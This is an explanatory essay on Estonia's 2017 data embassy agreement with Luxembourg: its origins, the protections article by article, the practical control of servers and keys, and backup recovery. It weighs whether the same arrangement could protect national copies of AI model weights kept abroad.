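# Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg as a model for keeping national copies of AI model weights abroad

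## Why Estonia put copies of its state registers in another country

A data embassy is a set of servers that one state, the depositing state, keeps in another, the host state, which is legally bound not to search the servers, seize them or enter the room where they stand. Estonia has the first one, in a Luxembourg government data centre, under an agreement that the two countries' prime ministers signed in June 2017. The servers hold copies of the registers the Estonian state runs on, such as the population register, the land register and the official text of the laws. The name is a little misleading. According to Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*, Jovan Kurbalija, who writes on digital diplomacy, objects to it because a protected data vault does not represent a country or negotiate for it.

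A government that relies on an AI model made abroad has roughly the same problem Estonia had. It could lose something it needs, so it might want a copy somewhere safe. The Estonian arrangement is an obvious template because it already exists and its text is short and public. Whether it fits depends a good deal on which threats Estonia wanted to guard against.

### A state without paper

When Estonia regained its independence in 1991, its officials had to use surviving paper archives to establish who the citizens were and who owned the land. Taavi Kotka, the government's chief information officer in the mid-2010s, told this story in his foreword to *Implementation of the Virtual Data Embassy Solution* (2015), a report by the Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications and Microsoft. He told it because officials could no longer rebuild the records this way. By 2015 the land register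 existed only as a database, and only the digital entry counted as evidence. A law took effect only once it appeared in the online State Gazette, and the state kept no paper copies. If those databases were lost, the state would have no paper record to fall back on and no authoritative way to establish who owned a given house.

In April 2007 attackers knocked scores of Estonian websites offline for two weeks, including those of the parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. For a while Estonia cut itself off from the outside internet, so nobody abroad could reach its government services. The Estonian account in the OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world* traces the need for a data embassy to that experience. But the attackers blocked access to websites and don't seem to have destroyed any register, and a spare copy of an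 intact database does little good unless somebody can run services from it. This partly explains why Estonian officials wanted a place from which the state could operate, rather than just a backup.

Russia's annexation of Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 raised a worse possibility, that Estonia could lose its territory. The Estonian government had been pursuing the data embassy idea since 2013, and the annexation made it more urgent. Kotka told the Financial Times in 2016 that Estonia had "a very aggressive neighbour" and wanted to remain a country "even if we don't have our territory" (quoted in Global Government Forum, *Estonia seeks safe location abroad to protect citizens’ data from hackers*, 2016).

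Officials call the aim digital continuity, which means a state's ability to maintain its services and the data it needs to function, whatever happens. The ministry and Microsoft sorted emergencies by how much the government would still control. Under "full control", ministers and technicians work normally inside the country. Under "fragile control", they are still in the country, but a cyberattack or a volatile security situation may keep some of them from their machines. Under "no control", the government works from abroad, and elected officials must be able to switch services to the foreign copy and remain in charge of them. This last case makes the choice of host especially delicate, because a government in exile has little to bargain with.

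### Three places for a server

By 2015 Estonia had been keeping backups in its embassies for about ten years. For the larger plan, the ministry and Microsoft described three kinds of site abroad: the server rooms of existing embassies, a data centre in an allied country, and a commercial cloud, where a company rents out its own computers over the internet. They presented these as complements to one another and to a government cloud at home, and did not rank them. Estonia eventually put the registers in a friendly government's data centre.

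Embassy server rooms had the best legal footing, because a host's police must stay out of an embassy, whatever its rooms contain. The weakness was probably the building, since an embassy is an office and a state that means to run its courts and treasury from a server room needs something sturdier. Luxembourg had state-owned data centres certified at Tier 4, a grade for centres that keep running through faults and unplanned events. Estonia had nothing equivalent, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept*.

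Estonia tested the commercial cloud option most thoroughly. In September 2014 the economics ministry, the justice ministry's registers agency (RIK) and the president's office agreed with Microsoft to test whether state services could run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Over three months the team moved the president's official website, which contains nothing secret but whose defacement would embarrass the country, and the State Gazette, without which the legislative system would stop. They stress-tested the Gazette and published and searched legal acts while it ran in the cloud. According to RIK's own account, *The Electronic State Gazette was moved temporarily to the Cloud*, no restricted data went with it.

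The ministry and Microsoft reported three core findings. First, Estonian law allowed the move, except for services that the Emergency Act treats as critical, but restricted data would require changes in the law. Second, moving the chosen services and running them abroad was technically feasible. The third, which is closer to advice, was that the government had to be flexible to benefit from new technology.

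Microsoft was testing its own product, so the favorable findings deserve some caution. The partners later ran a copy of the Land Register from Azure, a harder test that *Transforming digital continuity* (2016) describes as a success, though this too was a limited trial by the same two parties. The less flattering remarks are more informative. Microsoft conceded in *Groundbreaking project assesses public cloud for a more resilient Estonia* (2015) that the technology had been the easy part. There was also a practical warning that if the digital identity system stayed in Estonia and went down, the services in the cloud would fail too, because users could not log in.

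Estonia wanted full jurisdiction over its data, and Siim Sikkut, Kotka's successor, told Yuliya Talmazan of NBC News in *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy* that "No private cloud partner can really do that." Part of the difficulty is that renting space from a company involves more states. When a state puts its data in another government's building, only two states are involved. When it rents from a company, there is also the state where the company has its headquarters, whose laws bind the company and which may have its own reasons for wanting to see the data. The ministry and Microsoft had noted this extra party in 2015. The same problem arises with AI models, in a more awkward form.

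### Why nobody wanted to test the Vienna Convention

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations sets out how a host state must treat an embassy, its archives and its communications. Article 24 makes the archives and documents of a diplomatic mission inviolable at any time and wherever they may be. The ministry and Microsoft thought Estonia could credibly argue that this covers data on a server in someone else's building, just as it covers an embassy's papers in a warehouse across town. They cited the US State Department's position that documents can stay protected in the hands of a state's contractor. They also saw two other possible legal bases for protection, the parallel convention on consulates and the customary rule that a state's non-commercial property abroad is immune.

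Each of these arguments has weaknesses. Article 24 covers the archives "of the mission", but a land register is not obviously the archive of any mission, since it is part of the state's ordinary business at home. The consular route relies on a clause that lets a consulate take on further functions only if the host does not object, so the host can block it. The customary rule would need a court to accept that a database is non-commercial property in the relevant sense, and no clear precedent existed. The report concluded that Estonia would have well-founded arguments but no certainty that the host, or any third country, would respect them. Ian Walden, a professor of communications law at Queen Mary University of London, said in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that rules exist but their enforceability is "somewhat doubtful".

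Laura Kask, then chief legal officer in the government CIO's office, gave Microsoft the official reason for wanting firmer protection, which was that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out whether the Convention applied. The caution makes sense because a dispute over Estonian servers might well arise during an emergency and go before the host state's judges while the Estonian government was scattered or abroad. Even a win on appeal would not undo any copying investigators had already done.

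So Estonia asked for a dedicated agreement. Its preamble states that the Vienna Convention is "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data, but places the agreement in the Convention's spirit. Luxembourg's government told parliament in the explanatory memorandum to the approval bill (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi 7185*, 2017) that the data centre is not an embassy in law or in diplomacy, that the Convention does not apply to it, and that the agreement gives no privileges to individuals. The room remains Luxembourg's territory, and Estonia relies on the promises Luxembourg made about it in the agreement. Estonian officials have sometimes made stronger claims, as when Sikkut told Talmazan that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction".

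Most of those promises rest on two legal terms, inviolability and immunity from legal process. Inviolability means that the host must keep its own officials away from a place or thing and must also protect it from everyone else. Immunity is narrower and shields something only from courts and their orders. If a company won a judgment against Estonia for an unpaid debt and asked a Luxembourg court to seize Estonian servers, immunity would be enough to prevent the seizure. It would not protect the servers from a burglar, or from a foreign intelligence service that bribes a technician. For those threats, Estonia has to rely on the host's duty to protect what is inviolable. Under the 2017 agreement, the room and the data are inviolable, while the machines and software licences have immunity. The agreement also counts all the data and information systems that Estonia stores there as Estonian state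 archives, so their status does not depend on whether a land register, for example, belongs to a diplomatic mission.

### From London to Luxembourg

Estonia also considered Britain, possibly before Luxembourg. In July 2016 it was in talks with both countries, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Global Government Forum. A British government spokesperson confirmed initial discussions about "a joint data management project". According to the same report, Britain's vote to leave the European Union a month earlier had complicated matters and led Estonia to talk to Luxembourg as well. Kask later told Microsoft that Estonia chose Luxembourg because its data centres had very high certification, its government was willing to sign such an agreement, and it was small enough that Estonian officials could deal directly with the people who made the decisions.

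The responsible ministries of the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding on 14 November 2016. Prime ministers Jüri Ratas of Estonia and Xavier Bettel of Luxembourg signed the agreement on 20 June 2017, and a lease and a service agreement followed in October. The file on the bill in the Chambre des Députés suggests that the idea caused little alarm in Luxembourg. The Council of State, which reviews draft laws, objected only to the bill's title, which was partly in English. The deputies approved the bill on 14 November 2017 by 58 votes to 2, both votes against coming from the left-wing party déi Lénk, and the law appeared in the official journal on 6 December.

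Estonia took longer to approve the agreement. The Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, held only the first reading on 20 February 2018 (Delgross, *Estonia Will Set Up Data Embassy in Luxembourg*, 2018), though February is sometimes given as the date of approval. The second reading was scheduled for 21 March (Riigikogu, *Agenda for the 9th Working Week*, 2018). The agreement entered into force on 16 May 2018, according to the formal notice in the State Gazette (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Välislepingu jõustumine*, 2018).

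The data embassy was cheap for a national survival measure. ERR News' *Data embassy bill passes first reading in Riigikogu* put the cost at about €2.2 million over five years, with €1 million for setup and about €236,000 a year for rent and data links. A European Union regional fund was to pay 85 per cent of the total.

Estonia initially chose ten datasets, according to a factsheet from e-Estonia, the country's showcase for its digital services. Four concern property and money: the land register, the land cadastre (the record of plots and their boundaries), the treasury's information system and the register of taxable persons. The population register, the register of identity documents and the pension insurance register record who people are and what the state owes them. The other three are the business register, the State Gazette and e-file, the information system of the courts. A government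 forced abroad would need roughly these records to prove that it was still the government. According to Talmazan, the first four databases moved in June 2019, about six years after the idea first took shape, and the other six were due by September.

All ten are records that the Estonian state made about its own people, land and laws. No outside company has a claim to the contents, and Estonia did not need a foreign government's permission to copy them, so the 2017 agreement could deal only with safekeeping and did not have to settle who owned the records.

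### A different thing to store

An AI model that answers questions or writes software is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's output is useful. After that, anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its maker. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and the Estonian registers also come to terabytes. Running a model of that size is harder than storing it, because it needs many specialised processors and the electricity to power them. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these are called open weights. Others keep their weights closed and sell access to the model over the internet. A government that buys this access has no copy of the weights. It sends questions to the company's machines and gets answers only as long as the company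 keeps supplying them.

A tax authority or a hospital system might come to depend on an AI model from a foreign developer. War at home could then destroy the data centres where the model runs, or the cables that connect the country to it. Estonia feared the same kind of loss for its registers, and a copy in a friendly country would protect against it in much the same way. But the supply could also stop without a war. The developer might go bankrupt, withdraw the model or fall out with its customer, or the developer's state, meaning the state whose law governs the company, might forbid the export. To guard against this, a government would want a national copy, meaning a copy of the weights that it holds or has a right to use, so that it does not depend on the developer's continued service. Estonia faced no similar risk with records such as the land register, because the state had compiled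 them itself and nobody could withdraw them.

A national copy of a model's weights in a foreign data centre would therefore face one danger that the drafters of the 2017 agreement knew well and another that they had no reason to consider. The agreement bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the room where the machines are kept and prevents its courts from acting against the machines. Which of its protections for state register backups would also protect a copy of a model's weights?

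## What the 2017 agreement protects, clause by clause

Five of the agreement's ten articles determine how far the protection reaches. Article 1 defines the terms. Article 3 makes the room inviolable, and Article 5 gives the machines and software licences immunity. Article 6 makes the data inviolable and gives communications the same treatment that Luxembourg gives an embassy's. Article 7 limits what Estonia may use the room for. A government that wants to store something else under these rules should look for gaps between them, as anyone trying to get at an Estonian register would.

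### An agreement beside the Vienna Convention

The preamble calls the Vienna Convention "not sufficient" without giving reasons, but they are clear from the Convention's terms, because its protections belong to a diplomatic mission. Under Article 22, the host's officials may enter a mission's premises only if the head of the mission agrees. Article 24 protects the mission's archives and Article 27 its communications. A rack of servers in a government data centre has no head of mission to give that consent, and a court would first have to decide whether there was a mission at all. The 2017 agreement keeps most of the protections and replaces the parts that assume an embassy. An "authorised representative" named by Estonia replaces the head of mission, and a "dedicated data centre space" replaces the building.

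The preamble creates no duties of its own, but its statement that the agreement is in the Convention's spirit could guide an arbitrator where the articles are vague. Luxembourg's government, which denied that the centre was legally an embassy, described the privileges in the Chambre des Députés file only as largely inspired by the Convention. Refusing individuals any immunity is a large departure from the Convention, much of which is about people. In *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, a 2009 introduction for the United Nations, Denza explains that the Convention's privileges let missions work without fear of coercion through local law. The people who maintain the servers can still be coerced in this way.

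*The Estonian Data Embassy and the Applicability of the Vienna Convention* (Robinson, Kask and Krimmer, 2019), a six-page conference paper, considers whether Estonia could have stretched the Convention to cover the room. It presents the choice as one between giving state data similar diplomatic protection and updating the legal framework for a digital era. The paper offers its analysis as an early contribution to the discussion of how widely the Convention applies. Kask had been a lawyer for the Estonian government and had good reason to argue that the Convention already covered Estonian data, but she and her co-authors treated the question as open to debate.

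On the day of the vote in November 2017, Fernand Kartheiser, a Luxembourg deputy from the ADR party, filed a motion asking the government to work internationally on adapting the conventions between states to digital developments. The motion treated the Estonian agreement as a partial model. There is still no standard legal model for data embassies, as Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* points out, and each arrangement needs its own treaty. A state that wanted to protect model weights abroad would have to negotiate its own wording.

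### Article 1: where the protection starts and stops

Article 1 distinguishes the "data centre", which is the whole hosting facility, from the "premises", which are only the space that Luxembourg sets aside for Estonian data and equipment. The premises are inviolable. On this wording, the corridor, cooling plant and cable ducts outside remain ordinary parts of a Luxembourg building, so the host's police may stand outside the door of Estonia's server room. An embassy has somewhat wider protection. The Convention's definition of a mission's premises includes the land that goes with the building, whoever owns it, so police may not wait in an embassy's garden. The Datasphere Initiative's *How data embassies can promote data security for all* quotes that definition in summarising a 2019 law review article by Sierzputowski, who compared the agreement with the Convention.

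The agreement defines data and machines differently, though the difference had no effect in 2017. "Data and information systems" are assets that Estonia stores on the equipment in the room, whether or not Estonia created or owns them. "Equipment and licences" are assets that Estonia owns and uses to store data. The two countries' competent authorities must agree on these, which seems to give Luxembourg's state IT centre (the CTIE) a say in which machines come in.

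Estonia had compiled the registers and was to own the machines, so they met the agreement's definitions of protected data and equipment. On a plain reading, a foreign company's AI model weights would also count as protected data if Estonia stored them in the room, even if the company held all the rights in them. Processors that Estonia rented to run the model would not count as equipment, because Estonia would not own them. This interpretation rests only on the wording, and there is no sign that either government had such a case in mind. The October 2017 minutes of a Luxembourg parliamentary committee suggest that private companies, including the model's developer, could not get the same protection in their own name.

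### Article 3: the room

Article 3 makes the premises inviolable "and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". Requisition is the state taking property for public use. Attachment is a court freezing or seizing property to secure a claim, and execution is taking it to satisfy a judgment. The article also bars any Luxembourg official, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police", from entering without the prior approval of Estonia's authorised representative.

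Article 22 of the Convention lists the same four exemptions and has the same rule about entry, but it differs on emergencies. According to Denza, the host may not enter an embassy without the head of mission's consent, even in an emergency or when the people inside are abusing their protection. Denza recalls the most notorious abuse, when somebody inside the Libyan mission in London shot and killed a policewoman. Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and everyone in the building left the country protected by immunity.

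For the Estonian room, by contrast, Luxembourg may presume approval in case of fire or another emergency that requires immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. The 1963 convention on consulates has a similar rule, so in this respect the world's first data embassy resembles a consulate more than an embassy. The exception makes sense for a data centre for two reasons, which Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025) give in *Inviolability in the digital era* when discussing an identical clause in Luxembourg's later agreement with the International Committee of the Red Cross, where they both work. A fire in a data centre can destroy the data of many organisations at once, and the protected organisation may have nobody on site to notice the fire or open the door.

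### Article 5: the machines and licences

Under Article 5, equipment and licences that Estonia needs to operate the data centre and has put in place on the premises "enjoy immunity from every form of legal process". The Convention protects the furniture and other property inside an embassy only from search, requisition, attachment and execution. Article 5 gives broader protection against courts, as it should also stop an order to hand over a server or switch one off.

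The phrase also appears in the United Nations' 1946 convention on its own privileges, which protects the organisation's property wherever it is and whoever holds it. The Estonian agreement covers only equipment on the premises. Raab-Gray and Marelli suggest that it may simply not address equipment elsewhere, rather than deny it protection. Either way, Estonia would have no article to cite. A server sent to a workshop for repair would no longer be protected by the inviolability of the room, and Article 5 would be a doubtful basis for protecting it. Estonia would do better to remove the drives and send them home by diplomatic courier, which Article 6 allows.

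Article 5 does not require Luxembourg to guard the machines. This hardly matters while the machines stay in the room, because officials cannot reach them without entering it and Article 4 requires Luxembourg to protect the room.

The immunity also covers licences, so a software company in a payment dispute with Estonia could not use a Luxembourg court to seize or suspend the licence for a program that Estonia needs to run the data centre. But this immunity does not oblige the company to renew the licence when it expires or to send updates. A developer that wanted to cut off a government's AI model would probably start by refusing to do those things.

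### Article 6: the data and the traffic

Article 6 makes all the data and information systems that Estonia stores in the data embassy inviolable as state archives, whether or not they belong to a diplomatic mission. In that respect, it protects more than Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations.

The agreement is narrower in another respect, because Article 6 covers data stored in the premises, whereas a mission's archives are inviolable "wherever they may be" under Article 24 of the Convention. The difference could matter after a theft. Raab-Gray and Marelli cite the case over the American hostages in Tehran, in which the International Court of Justice found Iran in continuing breach of Article 24. Militants occupying the embassy claimed to hold documents from its archives, and Iranian authorities purported to describe the contents. The papers were therefore still protected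 after they had been taken. If a thief carried a drive out of the Estonian room, Luxembourg could argue that Article 6 no longer applied because the data were no longer stored in the premises. Estonia would have to rely on the preamble to argue that the agreement is in the spirit of the Convention, though it might well win.

The word "thus" in Article 6 is also ambiguous. The article makes the archives inviolable "and thus exempt from" the same four measures as the room. On a narrow reading, inviolability here means only those exemptions, so Luxembourg just has to refrain from certain official acts. On a broad reading, the exemptions are examples, and inviolability keeps its usual meaning, which includes a duty to protect. Article 4 expressly requires Luxembourg to protect the room, but no article expressly requires it to protect the data. The broad reading seems better, because the drafters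 chose a term with a settled meaning in diplomatic law and presumably knew that meaning. The choice of reading would matter most if an intruder reached the data without entering the room.

The rest of Article 6 concerns communications. Luxembourg must treat the official communications of the premises as it treats those of diplomatic missions. Estonia may use any code or encryption and may send material by diplomatic courier. Luxembourg may not censor or restrict any communication of the premises or compromise its confidentiality. The protection extends to storage devices, such as magnetic tapes and diskettes. If an event beyond both governments' control interrupts communications, the premises get the same priority treatment as embassies.

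Article 27 of the Convention is the model for most of this. It guarantees free communication between a mission and its government, and the host may not open or detain a diplomatic bag even when it suspects abuse. Denza recounts that perhaps the most controversial issue at the 1961 Vienna conference was whether embassies should have the right to install wireless transmitters. Few states had transmitters, and others feared being unable to control them inside embassies they could not enter. The delegates agreed to require the host's consent for a transmitter, but withdrew wording that might have implied a right to inspect it. A host that accepts a foreign state's computers today has much the same worry, but in 2017 Luxembourg accepted Estonian encryption without asking for any right of inspection.

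Article 40 of the Convention requires countries that a mission's messages pass through to protect them in transit. The 2017 agreement cannot impose that duty on other countries because it binds only Estonia and Luxembourg. Data travelling between Tallinn and Luxembourg have to cross other countries or their networks, where Estonia has to rely mainly on encryption.

### Article 7: what Estonia may not do there

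Unlike the other articles, which restrict Luxembourg, Article 7 restricts Estonia, which must not use the premises in any way incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. Article 41 of the Convention similarly bars using a mission's premises in ways incompatible with its functions. According to CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, spying that breaks the host's law violates Article 41.

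The Convention lists an embassy's functions, but the purpose of the Estonian room has to be inferred, mostly from the definition of the premises as a space meant for hosting Estonian data, information systems and equipment. Launching a cyberattack from the servers would clearly breach Article 7. Renting spare capacity to a company probably would too, because the company's data would not be Estonian.

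It is less clear whether the agreement covers running an AI model. The definition of equipment refers only to storage, which suggests that the facility is only for holding data. But the parties also agreed to host "information systems", and e-Estonia's *data embassy* describes the facility as capable of "operating the most critical services". If Estonia may run its population register from Luxembourg, it may presumably also run a model there that answers civil servants' questions. Selling access to the model would be much harder to defend.

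The limit in Article 7 exists for the host's benefit. Partners at Baker Botts, writing in Bloomberg Law about such treaties in general, note that the host state would want to ensure that nobody uses the facility for other purposes. Luxembourg could therefore complain to Estonia and, if talks failed, take the dispute to arbitration under Article 8. Only the two governments can use the arbitration clause, so it would not help a third state, or a company that believed Estonia was keeping an unlicensed copy of its software in the room. A third state could still press Luxembourg to act, and because Luxembourg is a small country, that pressure might influence it more than the terms of the agreement.

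Article 7 refers to rules of international law, and a national export ban is not one. If a developer's state forbade the export of a model and Estonia kept a copy anyway, Luxembourg could not cite the ban alone as a breach. It would need something more, such as a treaty in which Estonia had promised to respect the ban.

Article 7 also has no enforcement mechanism. Estonia would not lose inviolability by misusing the room, and Luxembourg has no right to enter to check. Luxembourg's officials might notice an unusual electricity bill or a surge in traffic, but they would have to ask Estonia for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, Luxembourg could go to arbitration or end the agreement on 24 months' notice (Article 10).

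### "Our territory, our jurisdiction"

The official Siim Sikkut called the room "our territory, our jurisdiction". ComplexDiscovery's *Data Embassies* includes a stronger description from the Georgetown Security Studies Review, which calls the data embassy "Estonian sovereign diplomatic territory within Luxembourg".

Under the 2017 agreement, the data centre remains Luxembourg territory. Luxembourg provides the space and Estonia pays for a lease, which would be odd if the space had become Estonian. Article 4 obliges Luxembourg to protect the premises against intrusion or damage "within the territory of Luxembourg". Luxembourg law governs matters the agreement doesn't cover (Article 8), and the parliamentary committee that reported on the bill understood this to include tax law. It noted that the centre could use an exemption in Luxembourg's VAT law for supplies connected with diplomatic relations,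 which it would need only if Luxembourg's VAT applied there. The committee also correctly stated that the centre is on Luxembourg's territory, though it attributed this to Article 1, which contains no such wording.

Hofman and How (2016) found in *Extraterritoriality* that some agreements between international organisations and their hosts use a stronger term, "extraterritoriality", alongside "inviolability", although the exact meaning of "extraterritoriality" is hard to pin down. The 2017 agreement does not use the word. The comparison with an embassy would not help Sikkut either, because an embassy also stands on the host's territory. If somebody murdered a technician in the Estonian room, the murder would have taken place in Luxembourg and Luxembourg's police would investigate it, though they would need Estonia's approval to enter once any emergency was over.

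Sikkut's other word, jurisdiction, is easier to defend. Taimar Peterkop, then head of the Estonian Information System Authority, made a more careful claim to Microsoft: "We have jurisdiction over that data." A state can make laws about its own registers wherever the copies are, so Estonian law can decide who may change a land register entry on a server in Luxembourg. Estonia has less power to enforce those laws there. *Data Extraterritoriality*, an article in the Texas Law Review, quotes the rule in the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, that a state may generally enforce its law only on its own territory unless international law gives it specific authority or the other government consents. In the agreement, Luxembourg consents to Estonia's access to the room and control of the data, but not to Estonian police making arrests or an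 Estonian court sitting there.

According to e-Estonia, the data embassy has "the same rights as physical embassies such as immunity", while the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* describes the privileges as "similar to those of a traditional embassy". Luxembourg's wording is more accurate because of the fire exception and because the agreement gives people no immunity.

The room is therefore still Luxembourg's territory, but the agreement limits what Luxembourg may do in it. This promise is weaker than sovereignty over the territory would be, because it lasts only as long as the agreement and does not bind other countries.

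### Five cases

No public record shows a court or arbitrator applying these articles, so the following cases are arguments from the wording.

If a company with an unpaid judgment against Estonia asks a Luxembourg court to seize the servers, Article 5 bars the seizure. Article 3 exempts the room from attachment and execution, and Article 6 does the same for the data. A bailiff may not enter without approval, because a bailiff is a person exercising public authority. The agreement does not prevent the company from suing Estonia in Luxembourg or from pursuing Estonian property elsewhere in the country. Those questions depend on the general law of state immunity.

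The answer is less certain if Estonia rents the servers and the leasing company goes bankrupt. Under Article 5, equipment that Estonia installs counts as Estonian assets, but Article 1 defines equipment as something Estonia owns. A trustee trying to recover the machines would cite Article 1, but would still need access to an inviolable room.

If Luxembourg detectives believe that a database in the data embassy contains proof of a fraud, Article 3 bars them from entering or searching the room, Article 5 from seizing the server, and Article 6 from searching the data. They can ask Estonia for the records through ordinary judicial cooperation, but Estonia can refuse.

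A leaked copy would be a harder case. Denza writes that, under the Convention, the host may not permit the use of a mission's archives in legal proceedings. Article 6 does not expressly ban this. If somebody sent the detectives a copy of the database, Estonia would have to argue that inviolability includes such a ban, even though the text mentions only search, requisition, attachment and execution. The prosecutor could reply that the copy did not come from the room, because the original is in Tallinn and identical copies are hard to tell apart. This problem arises less often with an embassy's paper files.

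If there is a fire, Article 3 lets firefighters enter without contacting Tallinn first. This permission covers entry for the emergency, but Article 6 still forbids officials to search or remove the data while they are inside.

It is harder to determine what else counts as an emergency. The event must require immediate protective measures and pose a possible danger to safety. A flood or a gas leak would qualify. A computer virus spreading from the Estonian servers to others in the building would require quick action, but would be hard to describe as a danger to safety unless it threatened something like the cooling or fire systems. The agreement does not name anyone to judge this, so in practice the official at the door would decide, and the two governments would deal with any dispute afterwards. It is also unclear whether Estonia could refuse entry during a fire. A presumption of consent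 normally gives way to evidence against it, so an explicit refusal might count, but a fire brigade would probably enter before the legal question was settled.

If Luxembourg's own intelligence service intruded remotely, the rule on entry in Article 3 would be of little use, because nobody would have physically entered the premises. Estonia would rely on Article 6 instead. Reading a state's archives remotely is still a search of them, and tapping the line would also prejudice the confidentiality of the communications. In a 2024 position paper that CCDCOE quotes, Austria's government similarly regards remote access to computers in an embassy without consent as prohibited, and it lists data embassies among the places whose computer infrastructure is inviolable. The 2017 text does not mention cyber intrusion, although Luxembourg's 2022 agreement with the Red Cross does.

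A foreign intelligence service is the more likely intruder, and the agreement offers much less protection against one. Austria notes in the same paper that such agreements bind only the states that made them. It adds that destroying government data in a data embassy may violate the sovereignty of both the state that owns the data and the state where the servers are. But this statement covers destruction, and a spy would usually prefer to copy the data. The Tallinn Manual's experts disagreed about whether states other than the host must respect even a real embassy's archives when they are stored on private servers.

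In 2017 the Luxembourg committee heard that the risk of an online attack was fairly small because the centre would have no link to the internet. This is probably a better defence than anything in the agreement, but it is incomplete. Estonia has to update its copies somehow, and the budget included data links, so an intruder could try to get in from the Estonian end. For model weights, this case would matter more than the others, since a thief who copied them would need only computers to run the model.

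The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives an embassy's technical staff full immunity from criminal proceedings, and immunity from civil proceedings for what they do in the course of their duties. The 2017 agreement gives neither immunity to an engineer who maintains the Estonian servers, so a Luxembourg judge may summon the engineer as a witness and punish a refusal to appear.

Whether the judge may ask about the data is less clear. Estonia would argue that ordering an engineer to describe a database or type in a password amounts to indirectly searching the archives, which Article 6 forbids. That seems right in principle, and a judge who took inviolability seriously would probably accept it. But no article protects an engineer who refuses to answer while this is being argued, and Estonia might learn of the summons only after the engineer had complied. The later agreement with the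 Red Cross dealt with contractors, but in 2017 Estonia's practical safeguard was to ensure that nobody under the jurisdiction of a Luxembourg court could open the data alone.

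## Who controls the room, the machines and the keys

The 2017 agreement does not specify in detail who can reach the machines or who holds the encryption keys, which determine whether anyone in Luxembourg could open the Estonian data without Estonia's help. In de Pommereau's *World's first 'data embassy'* (2017), Mikk Lellsaar, who headed the state cloud department at Estonia's economics ministry, said that Estonia wanted "to be sure that the control is in our hands". Estonia largely has legal control, but its physical control is more limited because Luxembourg runs the building, telecommunications companies run the cables, and private manufacturers made the equipment.

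### From the building to the software

The building appears to belong to LuxConnect, a state-owned Luxembourg data centre company. The source for this is *Estonia's Data Embassy Initiative* (Kolessova, 2023), a master's thesis based on five interviews, mostly with people who had helped to set up the data embassy. Kolessova places the site in Bissen, but de Pommereau places it in Betzdorf. Luxembourg's state IT centre, the CTIE, is the country's competent authority under the agreement.

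Whoever runs the building controls the electricity, the cooling and the front door. The centre's Tier 4 design copes with faults, but it can't stop an operator from deliberately switching everything off. Luxembourg could also refuse to let Estonia's representative in. Article 2 forbids both, since it requires Luxembourg to provide the premises in full working condition and give the representative access, but Estonia could not turn the power back on from Tallinn. Cutting the power or barring the representative would not let Luxembourg read anything stored there, and it would damage Luxembourg's reputation for hosting the data of states and international institutions. According to the committee minutes in the Chambre des Députés file, that reputation was the main economic benefit Luxembourg expected.

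Neither government fully controls the network. The companies that own the cables between Tallinn and Luxembourg, or a state that pressures them, could cut a line or copy the traffic. If Estonia encrypts the traffic properly, the copy would show only when data moved and how much. A cut would do more harm, because the copies in Luxembourg would start to go out of date and nobody in Estonia could use a service running there. Estonia's National Audit Office, Riigikontroll, found in *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage* that emergency help, public warnings and payments between banks in Estonia would generally remain available without data links, but seriously impaired.

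Estonia owns the servers, which stand in what Microsoft said would look like a regular server room. Ownership gives little protection against someone with physical access, who could unplug a server, remove its disks or attach a recording device, so it matters who enters the room from day to day. Someone has to replace failed disks, and Estonian engineers are more than 1,500 kilometres away. Kolessova counts a data centre's trained staff as an advantage over an embassy's server room, which suggests that Luxembourg employees do some of the hands-on work. The lease sets out who is responsible for what, but it is confidential.

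Article 3 leaves a small gap. It bars any Luxembourg "official or person exercising any public authority" from entering without approval, but a LuxConnect technician is arguably neither. Luxembourg's government read the article more broadly when it told parliament that nobody may enter without Estonia's authorisation. Estonia could close the gap more reliably with its own lock than by relying on either reading. The original concept, which Kolessova attributes to Taavi Kotka and Innar Liiv, called for a physically isolated space with its own security devices.

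Estonian administrators presumably run the software from Estonia, but suppliers can still affect it through updates. A dishonest or hacked supplier could ship a flaw in an update, and a supplier under pressure from its own government could stop sending updates.

Estonia uses keyless signature infrastructure (KSI) to detect tampering. KSI lets Estonia check a record against a short cryptographic fingerprint taken earlier. If anybody has changed even one digit since then, the fingerprint no longer matches, so Estonia could show which of two versions of the land register is genuine. The check would not stop anybody from deleting both versions, or catch an entry that was already false when the clerk made it. So e-Estonia is too generous when it describes KSI as securing the data embassy against cyberattacks and crises.

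### Getting a register to Luxembourg and back

One of Kolessova's interviewees recalled that from 2005 Estonia copied registers onto hard drives and sent them to its embassies by diplomatic bag. Kotka and Liiv wanted weekly copies instead of quarterly or half-yearly ones. They wanted the copy of the State Gazette to be updated in real time, because a missing amendment there means that the law itself is wrong.

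Engineers judge a backup by its recovery point and its recovery time. The recovery point is when the newest usable copy was made, and anything entered after that is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes to restore the service from that copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that a register receives 50 new entries every hour. Every night at 2:00 Estonia sends the day's changes to Luxembourg, and by 4:00 they have arrived and passed their checks. If the data centre in Tallinn burns down at 20:00, the newest copy is 18 hours old and 900 entries are lost. If it burns down just before 4:00, the new copy is still incomplete, so Estonia has to use the previous night's copy, which is almost 26 hours old, and loses nearly 1,300 entries. The worst-case gap is the interval between copies plus the time a copy takes to arrive and pass its checks.

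Restarting the register could take about thirteen and a half hours. Suppose ministers need an hour to decide and the people who hold the keys need another two to assemble. Loading 10 terabytes from backup storage at 500 megabytes a second would take about five and a half hours. Starting and checking the applications would take another four, and redirecting users would take one more.

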